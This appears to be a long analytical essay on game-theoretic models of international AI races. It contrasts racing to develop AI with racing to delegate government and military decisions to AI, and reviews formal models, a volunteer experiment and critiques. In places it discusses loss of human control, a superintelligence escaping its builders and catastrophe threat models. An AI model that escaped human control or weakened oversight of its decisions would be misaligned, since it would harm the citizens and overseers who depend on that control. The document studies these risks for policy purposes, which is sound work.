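This result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country creates the whole risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country made catastrophe more likely. The delegation race differs more fundamentally, because most of k falls on the state that delegates. If the northern state keeps officials in its courts and ministries, its citizens can still contest decisions even if nobody in the south can. A state that stops delegating removes its own k whatever its rival does, so the delegation race is easier to leave than the development race, as long as l is small.

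### Who bears the cost

The game so far treats each state as a single person, but rulers make the choice and their citizens live with most of the consequences. Suppose a society loses 6 when it gives up human control (k = 6), while g is still 3 and l is still 4. Because 6 is larger than both, this society should keep people in charge whatever its rival does. But if its rulers feel only a third of that loss, they act as though k were 2, which puts them in the prisoner's dilemma, and they delegate. If the rival also delegates, the rulers count their loss as 2, but their society loses 6. It would have lost only 4 if they had kept people in charge.

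With these numbers, rulers who trust their rival to keep people in charge will do the same if they feel more than half of the harm that delegating does to their society. If they feel more than two thirds of it, they will keep people in charge whatever the rival does. A country could therefore change the international game through domestic measures, such as letting courts hold ministers personally responsible for automated decisions. The rival could still exploit it. If the country's rulers feel the full harm of 6 and the rival's rulers feel only 2, the country keeps people in charge while the rival delegates. The country then loses 4, which is still 2 less than it would lose by copying the rival.

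Economists have found the same problem among companies. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model firms that choose how many AI agents to deploy and how much to spend on checking them. The less a firm has to pay for the failures of unchecked agents, the less it spends on checking, until its spending falls to the feasible minimum. The model is about profit, but a government that faces no consequences for wrong decisions about its citizens has a similar incentive. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a development race between firms that care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of society's losses.

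As rulers delegate more decisions to AI, they may also feel a smaller share of the harm, because they depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their people's labour, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Its claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty is overstated, because Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich and spend a lot of their oil money on citizens. These two countries are better evidence that a government can provide for its people without letting them control it.

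Rulers may also fail to notice costs that they will eventually bear themselves, as ministers did with the automated welfare debts. *The Chancellor Trap* argues that complaints would have overwhelmed a human-staffed department much sooner. Rulers who feel a third of the cost may therefore underestimate their own losses, and better information could change their choice even if they cared nothing for their citizens.

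Other rulers may want to replace their officials, because machines might be more obedient. Suppose that for these rulers k is −1, so they would delegate even without a rival. If both governments think this way, each values mutual delegation at 1 and mutual restraint at 0. This game is called Deadlock, and a treaty can't help, because both governments prefer mutual delegation to mutual restraint. The citizens of each country still lose 6.

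### Delegating some decisions

A real government can delegate some decisions and keep others. Suppose it has ten offices and its rival has automated all ten of its own. The government loses 0.4 for each office it keeps in human hands, so it loses 4 if it keeps all ten, as before. Suppose also that the harm to society from losing control grows with the square of the number of offices automated, because the remaining officials find it harder and harder to check the machines. That harm is 0.06 for one automated office, 0.54 for three, and 6 for all ten.

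The government then serves its society best by delegating three offices. It loses 0.54 in control and 2.8 by keeping the other seven, a total of 3.34, compared with 4 if it delegates nothing and 6 if it delegates everything. But if its rulers feel only a third of the loss of control, they gain from delegating each office in turn, so they delegate all ten. Even the tenth adds only 0.38 to their loss from reduced control, and delegating it spares them the 0.4 they would lose by keeping it.

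The result depends on how the harm grows as a state automates more offices. If most of the harm came from automating the first office, partial delegation would be much less attractive. The result also assumes that an office is either in human hands or not, but people can lose control of an office while still working in it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Alexandr Wang co-wrote before he joined Meta, recommends that armed forces bring AI into command but warns that the speed of events could reduce the person in the loop to clicking "accept, accept, accept". A state in that position incurs much of k even though a human still formally makes the decision.

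People may also keep control of a rule while giving up the decisions made under it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites reports that Israeli officers set the threshold above which a targeting system called Lavender could mark a person as a target. The threshold is an important human decision, and an officer can change it. But if nobody has time to check whether a particular person should be marked, the army has delegated the decision about that person to the system.

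### Acting on mistaken beliefs

Governments act on what they believe g and l to be. Suppose the true values are g = 1 and l = 1.5, and k = 2. Neither state has any reason to delegate, whatever the other does. But if both governments believe g = 3 and l = 4, they think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both delegate and lose 2. They may not discover the mistake for a long time, because the surest way to learn the true value of l is to be the only state that has not delegated.

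Such mistakes are likely because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, measures of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, and two governments can reach different conclusions about who is stronger. A state may also not know that its rival has already broken into its systems. Experts disagree about the worst losses. Some fear that advanced AI could disarm a country by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat even superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind would suffer a smaller loss, l, than it fears. This debate is mainly about the development race, but a general staff deciding whether to automate faces the same uncertainty.

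In a stag hunt, a state also needs to judge what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will keep people in charge with probability p, it should do the same when k is larger than pg + (1 − p)l. With g = 3, l = 4 and k = 3.5, p must be more than one half. If k rises to 3.9, p only has to be more than one tenth, so the states need less trust in each other when losing control would be worse.

Talk of a race can therefore help start one. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, while American politicians say a race is already under way. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. If the two countries are in a stag hunt, each such statement gives the other country a reason to lower its estimate of p.

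### The dispute over which game it is

Nearly all arguments about which game states are playing concern the development race. Those who see a prisoner's dilemma stress what a country would lose by coming second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful", because falling months behind could leave a country behind for good. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence cannot work for superintelligence as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, but those who fear superintelligence think that building one already amounts to using it, and a rival that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe well above 50 per cent.

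Catalini and colleagues formalize this view. They define a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. Making AI safer slows capability growth, so a state that pauses for safety becomes less secure, and both states cut safety to the minimum. They expect this to push states into deploying AI agents faster than people can verify the agents' work, which is close to a delegation race.

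The formula doesn't quite establish a prisoner's dilemma. If both states add one unit of capability, the security of each changes by 1 − ψ. When ψ is less than 1, racing makes both more secure, so they see no dilemma. A dilemma arises if ψ is greater than 1, or if one counts the harm from badly controlled AI, which the formula omits. Catalini and colleagues leave it out because defeat by a rival seems immediate, while the danger from AI lies in the future. In the terms of the illustration, the states in their model act as though k were zero. Many governments may behave this way, but that doesn't show that racing benefits them.

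*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding sudden new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. But adding existential risks that accumulate as the race goes on can create conditions for cooperation.

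Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) makes the basic objection to the arms-race view by comparing three games. In her arms race, a player who builds loses 1, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other, so both build. In her "suicide race", everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, so nobody should. Her "safety-or-suicide race" falls between these two, because building carries a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything. If the other player holds back, building has an expected value of −1 and holding back has a value of 0. If the other builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10. Each player should therefore do what it expects the other to do, which makes the game a stag hunt.

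Her payoffs also show how hard it is to justify stopping alone when the harm is shared. They produce a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent and a stag hunt when it is between 45 and 90 per cent. A player should hold back while the other builds only if the chance is above 90 per cent. At that level of risk, the other player will probably destroy everything anyway, so holding back mainly saves the one unit the player would lose by building.

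*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, generalises the objection and replies to Ash. A country that builds superintelligence alone wins a prize W if it keeps control and suffers a disaster of size D if it does not. If q is the chance of losing control, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. When q exceeds the threshold W/(W + D), this value is negative and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is correct only if disaster is as bad as winning is good. If disaster is nine times worse, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times worse, 1 per cent. The harm a country would suffer by losing the race does not affect the threshold, because the calculation concerns a country whose rival is holding back.

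The essay therefore changes the premise about the danger of racing, but not Ash's fear of coming second. If the rival is building, building remains the better response for any q below 1, since the disaster would strike both countries anyway. The conclusion is thus narrower than the title suggests, because the argument shows that a treaty could be stable but gives no country a reason to stop on its own. In a comment, the author adds that restraint could become the only equilibrium at high levels of risk if the loser's AI could also cause the disaster, because a second builder would then add to the danger. The values of W and D are also open to dispute. One reader noted that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might personally value winning very highly.

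Other papers reach a stag hunt with similar arguments. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that any AI powerful enough to justify a race would also threaten the state that built it, so each state would prefer not to build if it trusted the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a post making the same case, identifies its crucial premise as the possibility that losing control would do more harm than winning would do good. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are equilibria when it is intermediate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high. This order matches the three columns of the table above, although the firms in their model can watch and respond to each other.

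The delegation race has had much less attention. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes one in which the defence minister of a mid-sized state negotiates with a rival over drones that can find and kill people without human confirmation. The minister's best outcome is to press ahead while the rival keeps to a limit, and both would prefer a verified limit to an arms race. This ranking of outcomes, which is stipulated in the scenario, makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the minister feared losing control of the drones more than he valued an advantage in the air, he would be in a stag hunt instead.

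We also can't infer which game states are playing from the fact that they are racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines several cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates, afraid that their enemies will get the prize first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and seeing other cities drag theirs in is no evidence of treasure. A commenter on the piece objected that the competitors all live inside the same walls, because a superintelligence that escaped from one of them would threaten everyone. This objection is strong when applied to the development race.

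Grace's picture of separate cities suits the delegation race better, because a state that automates its tax office and courts brings the horse inside its own walls. Automating these offices brings little military advantage, so g and l are both small, and a society that values control over them should keep it whatever its rival does. If the government automates them anyway, the more likely reasons are cost or rulers who do not feel the loss of control that their citizens do. With armies, l can include defeat, and a malfunction can cross the border. The two games are most plausible there, a prisoner's dilemma if k is smaller than g and a stag hunt if k is larger.

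## What models and experiments on AI races have found

Nearly all formal work on AI races is about the race to develop AI. The models give different results on whether a greater danger makes a race less intense, and on whether rivals should know each other's progress. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions, some of which fail when states are delegating government decisions to AI instead of building it.

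### Precautions and knowledge of rivals

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster for everyone, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

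Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping its precautions, so µ, the maximum ability, shows how much ability matters compared with recklessness.

With µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

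| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

If neither of the two bitter enemies in the first column knows its own capability, each has an even chance of winning, and a small cut in safety raises that chance only slightly. The cut also makes disaster more likely in all the cases where the team would have won anyway. At µ = 2, these two effects just balance when both teams take full precautions, so neither gains by cutting safety and there is no disaster.

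If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A weak team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, because it is unlikely to win if it is careful. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and a third of races end in disaster.

If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level that matches its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1, for example, it chooses a safety level of 0.1. The laggard could then draw level only by abandoning every precaution, which would make disaster certain, so it doesn't try. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard could overtake it and still keep some precautions. A race this close therefore has a 90 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more makes the race safe. The average chance of disaster over all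 possible leads is 42 per cent.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because a team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them. But adding teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 10, where µ measures how much capability matters, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to take risks with safety.

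The finding that knowledge is dangerous, which has attracted the most attention, depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this assumption with a contest in which luck also matters. Two states choose their precautions as before, but a parameter m, called decisiveness, determines how much a higher score raises a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 per cent of the time when m = 1 and 99 per cent when m = 50.

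They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Knowing each other's capabilities has two opposite effects. Some states learn that they are far apart and take more care, while others learn that they are close and take less. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In one example they plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness (m) is above 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 wins just 65 per cent of the time. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues therefore holds for a race in which the slightest lead decides the winner, but not for every race.

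In another version of the model, the losing state can also cause a disaster, for instance while testing its own system. Each state then benefits less from being careful, because its rival's carelessness may still ruin it, so both become less careful.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also look for these effects in history, with mixed success. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet missile force, and the United States hurried to build its own because it believed it was far behind. This fits their account of what a state does when it thinks it is weak and cannot see its rival's strength. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to their 40. According to the model, such a large and well-known gap should have calmed the race, yet the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The model also covers only how carelessly a state builds, not how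 many missiles it builds.

### A catastrophe that both sides share

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) has the bleakest results. It models two states that are both close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The first state to deploy pays a cost I. The AI works with probability π, in which case that state collects a prize V and the other gets little or nothing. Otherwise, both suffer a disaster of size D.

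Suppose that π is one half, I = 10, D = 100 and V = 60, and that the second state gets no share of the prize. A state that deploys first expects 30 from the prize, minus 50 for the risk of disaster and 10 for the cost, for a total of −30. A state that lets its rival go first gets no prize and faces the same risk, so it expects −50. Each state therefore rushes to deploy, even though it expects to lose 30 and would get 0 if neither deployed.

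Under these assumptions, going first is better than going second whenever the prize is worth more than I/π, which is 20 here. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 120. Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". If the disaster becomes ten times worse, the upper value rises to 1,020 and the lower one stays at 20. A worse disaster therefore doesn't deter states from racing, but widens the range of prizes for which racing is against their own interests.

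Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy, so the size of the disaster cancels out, like the shared harm h in the illustrative game. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds its fire can expect to survive as long as its rival is also deterred, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan argues that an AI race has no such safe status quo, because the rival will deploy its system whatever the state does.

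In Tan's model, AI becomes safer the longer researchers work on it before deployment, so both states would gain if one state's patience delayed the other. The calculation excludes this possibility by making the strong assumption that the rival still deploys at the same moment and with the same level of safety. That may describe the last weeks before deployment fairly well, but it is much less applicable to a government deciding whether to start a ten-year programme.

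A state's wish to prevent disaster can make the rush worse if it trusts its own AI more than its rival's. Suppose it believes that its own AI has a 60 per cent chance of working and its rival's only 50 per cent. If a disaster would do harm D = 100, going first reduces the expected harm by 10, which covers the whole cost of deploying. The state would then go first even if the prize were worth nothing. If both states believe their own AI is the safer one, a larger potential disaster makes each more eager to go first.

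Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. In the numerical example, the suicide region disappears once the state that comes second can expect about 45 per cent of the prize. Neither state then gains enough from being first to justify a deployment that would otherwise be a mistake.

Abraham and colleagues use fairly similar payoffs but reach the milder conclusion that a large enough shared loss makes mutual caution stable. The loss has to exceed the gain from accelerating alone, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of being first, B the value of being second, and x a cautious country's chance of being first against a rival that accelerates. If A = 100, B = 20 and x is 25 per cent, that gain is 20, so a shared loss of 10 leaves the two countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared loss of 30 puts them in a stag hunt.

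Tan attributes the difference to timing. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries choose before the race begins, when each can still hope that the other will be cautious. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and each state assumes the other will accelerate. The two results are compatible. Two countries facing a shared loss of 30 could keep an agreement made at the start, but if they miss that chance and both accelerate, neither has a reason to slow down alone.

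Abraham and colleagues also examine a version in which each country chooses a pace and keeps to it until one of them builds AGI, earning ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If the shared loss is 10, a country that accelerates alone gains a net 10 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable only if a cautious country earns at least 1.1 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn at least 10 more per round. Believing that AGI is near therefore makes mutual caution harder to sustain, even if nothing else changes.

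Countries that can react to each other can also cooperate by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does. This works if AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any given round and both countries are better off in the meantime when both are cautious than when both accelerate. Each country must also be able to notice when the other cheats.

### Firms that can slow down

Fudenberg and Koh model two AI firms that can change speed at any moment. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Danger arises only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it grows or stays the same as that gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at top speed or "pace" by staying level with safety research.

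In one example, safety research moves at half of a firm's top speed. A firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when its own capability advances at top speed, and fall at a rate of 1 when its rival's does. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each gains half a unit of speed, and its profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. Both firms therefore do better by racing if disaster strikes at a rate below 0.5, and in that case restraint can't last.

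If the rival will race whatever the leader does, a leader that slows to the pace of safety research gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in growth but removes the danger for as long as it stays in front. Slowing down alone is more profitable than racing if the rate of disaster is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, each firm does best by racing if it expects the other to race, but both can also sustain the slower pace together, which they would prefer. At a rate of 0.9, a firm that cares only about profit won't slow down alone, even though a leader with a small head start that slows down and then resumes racing loses only about 1.5 per cent of its expected profits if its rival never stops racing.

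The result for high danger depends on the leader being able to make the world safer by slowing down, at least until the rival catches up. This is plausible if the leader's systems are much more dangerous than the rival's, but less so as the gap narrows, because the rival will soon reach the same level of danger.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its work on a system from a rival for some time, it can build a lead before the rival reacts and keep it afterwards. When danger is moderate, pacing survives only if the period of hidden work is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models.

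### Why the models disagree

In *Racing to the Precipice* it is safest for teams to know nothing, whereas in the model with changing speeds it helps if firms can see each other. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their precautions only once, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how tempting it is to cut corners. Firms that can change speed can also use it to detect cheating and respond. This second use seems at least as important for governments, which revise their policies every few years or more often, though a government in the last weeks of a close race may be closer to the older model.

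The models also differ in what one side's restraint does to the danger:

| Model | Effect of one side's restraint on the danger | Effect of a worse disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Reduces it if that side wins | All sides take more care |
| Abraham and colleagues | None if the other side accelerates | Mutual restraint can become stable |
| Tan | None | States still rush, and more often against their own interests |
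| Fudenberg and Koh | Reduces it while that side leads | Restraint can pay even against a rival that races |

The entry for Armstrong and colleagues follows from how they measure enmity (e), which is how bad losing the race is relative to a disaster. If a disaster becomes worse while losing stays as bad as before, e falls and every team takes more precautions.

Whether making governments afraid of AI would slow a race therefore depends on the technology. If any careless builder can destroy everyone, fear gives a state no reason to hold back when it is sure its rival will build. If most of the danger comes from the most advanced system, the state that owns that system has a reason to hold back. Nobody has measured which description is closer to the truth, and the answer may change as laggards catch up.

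### An experiment with paid volunteers

All these models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people actually do. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round.

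The company that had gone furthest won a £2 prize, and the two companies shared it if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum that differed between groups. For example, if the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner that had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

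Volunteers chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting any data, the researchers had registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90 per cent. They later added a group with a maximum of 10 per cent, which chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time, a statistically significant but modest difference from the other two groups. A separate test of each volunteer's taste for gambling did not predict how they played.

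The rules help explain why a high maximum risk had so little effect. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize instead of half. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, that round adds only 10 per cent. Always playing safe was therefore a poor strategy against an opponent who did the same, and a volunteer who suspected that the other had worked this out would not want to stay safe either.

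The clearest pattern was that volunteers imitated their opponents. The odds that a volunteer chose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The effect in the paper's title was much weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, the effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers had not preregistered either pattern, and they warn against interpreting the results as causal.

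The design may also have encouraged laggards to gamble, because only winners could suffer a setback, so a company that was behind risked nothing by playing recklessly unless it caught up. States may behave differently. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a laggard that must decide whether to use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it refrains unless it catches up with the leader. In their summary of this work, Emery-Xu and his co-authors report that falling behind should lead to recklessness mainly between bitter enemies.

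An experiment with paid volunteers can show that ordinary people take a lot of risks in a race-like game, and that they respond more to their opponent than to a stated level of danger. It can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, since every volunteer had a rival. It also leaves out the central feature of Tan's model, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Governments have far more than £2 at stake, take months over decisions, employ people to challenge one another's views, and can talk to their rivals. These differences could make them more careful. But officials also answer to leaders who fear looking weak, a pressure the volunteers on Prolific did not face.

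### The objection that there is no such race

Some critics reject the premise that the United States and China are in a race of this form. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that there is no finish line, because military AI capabilities keep accumulating, and that knowledge of AI leaks so quickly that a leader often speeds up its competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how the model worked, but the release showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies also copy rivals by training on their models' answers. Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese firms had with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

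The United States and China may have different goals. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced AI systems, while China may care more about spreading AI through its economy. If so, a model of the race that gives both countries the same goal would misdescribe at least one of them.

If Arbel and Tokson are right that a laggard can soon copy the leader, the models imply a milder race. The value of being second (B) rises towards the value of being first (A), so states gain less by accelerating. In Tan's model, the second state's share of the prize grows and the suicide region closes. A lead is also less decisive in the sense used by Emery-Xu and his co-authors.

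The objection is weaker against models without a finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously and may race for a temporary lead. A state could do the same if it feared a war during the months when it was behind. Arbel and Tokson also accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute those leads to factories and tacit skill, which are harder to copy than software, but large computing centres need factories too.

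The dispute is sharpest over AI that improves itself. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would give anyone a lasting lead, because technologies normally show diminishing returns and competitors would soon start improving their own systems in the same way. Technologies do generally follow this pattern, but the evidence comes mostly from ones that did not help design their successors. Arbel and Tokson also concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but argue that building it before anyone can control it would be reckless. That is a good reason not to race, but some may be racing anyway.

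States can also race because they believe a race is under way. The American government called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race", and Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite pursue its users' goals. Arbel and Tokson agree that talk of a race can create one. Their argument is therefore more useful as advice to governments about what they stand to gain than as a prediction of what governments will do.

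### What carries over to delegation

Arbel and Tokson are unusual in connecting the race to develop AI with the handover of decisions to it. They expect competition to push officials into giving AI agents too much authority to gain speed, and they point to drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. They argue from incentives and this one example, without a formal model. Each assumption in the existing formal models can still be checked to see whether it holds for the race to delegate decisions.

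The trade-off between precautions and performance is the part of these models that applies best to human control over government. A human check is a precaution that takes time, but a state with much better AI than its rival could keep the check and still act first. This matches *Racing to the Precipice*, in which competitors take precautions when their lead is comfortable but not when it is narrow. We should therefore expect armies of nearly equal strength to drop human checks soonest. Decisiveness also matters, and it is much higher in competition between air defences than between tax offices.

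Tan's result does not apply well here, because most of the harm from delegation falls on the state that delegates and so does not cancel out. There is also no single moment of deployment after which the slower state has lost, unless the faster one attacks.

Mutual restraint should be easier to maintain in a race without a finish line, because there is no final prize worth breaking an agreement for. Suppose the payoffs in the illustrative prisoner's dilemma (g = 3, l = 4, k = 2) recur every year. A state that secretly delegates gains 1 a year until its rival notices and copies it, and from then on both lose 2 a year. If the government values each year's payoff at 90 per cent of the previous year's, cheating leaves it better off only if the secret lasts more than ten years. If its leaders expect to lose office soon and value each year's payoff at only 70 per cent of the previous year's, four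 years of secrecy are enough.

These figures don't account for war. If the cheating state could use its faster army to defeat its rival in the first year, it would not need to keep the secret for long. Mutual restraint is therefore much more fragile when it covers armies that could win by surprise than when it covers ministries or armies that could survive a first strike.

A state can easily hide changes to its rules for using AI, so cheating may go unnoticed for longer than in a race to build large computing centres. But a state that delegates to AI in secret may lose its advantage as soon as its rival changes its own rules, though only if the rival already has AI of similar quality. A firm that accelerates in secret, by contrast, keeps its lead after its rival finds out.

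The volunteers saw every move their opponent made, but governments imitating each other would be reacting to announcements, purchases and rumours, which are poor evidence of who makes decisions. For example, the American drone command has not transferred any decision to a machine, but a rival general staff could reasonably suspect that it soon will, and might drop its own human checks first.

Delegating decisions to AI may also be easier to undo than developing it, at least at first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that is already too advanced remains dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. A minister who again requires an official to sign off on decisions removes much of the danger at once. States could therefore respond to a violation by delegating for a year and then returning to human control together, so that one misunderstanding doesn't have to end restraint permanently.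 But they can do this only while they still employ officials who know how to make the decisions.

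## Selection among states and the difficulty of going back

The models and experiments assume that somebody decides whether to race. But people could also lose control of their governments without any leader choosing that outcome, if some governments delegated more than others, for whatever reason, and gained power as a result. Some governments already automate because of cost and distrust of officials, with no foreign rival in mind, so some of the differences that competition would select among already exist.

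In 2015 Dafoe named a theory of how competition steers the use of technology in general "military-economic adaptationism". States differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise themselves around them. Some combinations make a state richer or better at fighting. Other states copy these, and those that don't lose wealth, territory or influence to those that do. Eventually, states with advantageous combinations hold most of the world's power, whether or not their people wanted those combinations. Dafoe thought that the scale of analysis matters a great deal. Competition may prove to have ruled out most alternatives over several centuries, even though a historian of one ministry in one decade will mostly find individual choices.

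How fast delegation spreads depends heavily on how readily states copy one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states holding a tenth of the world's power delegate and then grow by 4 per cent a year, while the rest keep people in charge and grow by 2 per cent. If no state copies or conquers another, the delegating states hold 23 per cent of the world's power after fifty years and 44 per cent after a century. The others would have a long time to notice and respond, but much less if one short war persuaded every general staff to copy the winner.

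States can also come to resemble each other without copying. The Scholar's Stage's *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe* compares three regions that went through long periods of warfare and developed similar institutions. The essay likens them to Arctic hares, which are white because white hares survive in the snow, not because snow turns them white. It adds that states under different pressures will not develop the same features. Whether this reasoning applies to delegation therefore depends on how strong the pressure on today's states is.

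### Rivalry and the spread of technology

Milner and Solstad tested part of this mechanism in *Technological Change and the International System*. They observe that governments often obstruct new technology because established industries and landowners lobby against it. Leaders who fear other states should be more willing to override these groups, and leaders have more to fear when power is spread evenly, because more potential opponents are then strong enough to challenge them. Milner and Solstad therefore predict that countries will adopt technology faster when world power is less concentrated.

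Their data cover twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. For each country, technology and year, they calculated the growth in units per person. They stopped counting a technology once it became outdated, so that a country that sent fewer telegrams after it had telephones would not appear to be falling behind.

To measure concentration, they averaged each state's shares of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. They combined these averages into an index that equals 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything. With four states, shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent give an index of 0.2, and shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give 0.6. The real index ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

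When the concentration index was one standard deviation lower (0.24 instead of 0.28), countries' use of a technology grew by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26, nearly a third faster. Over twenty years, use would roughly triple at the higher rate and reach about 2.3 times its starting level at the lower one. The effect of concentration was larger than those of war, civil war or a comparable change in how democratic a country was. It grew by about 20 per cent when the researchers left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

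Sweden illustrates how war can push a state to adopt a technology it had resisted. Its parliament had refused to fund railways for more than a quarter of a century, and opponents warned, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, more than a thousand miles away. Nobody at first expected an attack on Sweden, but parliament soon approved large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

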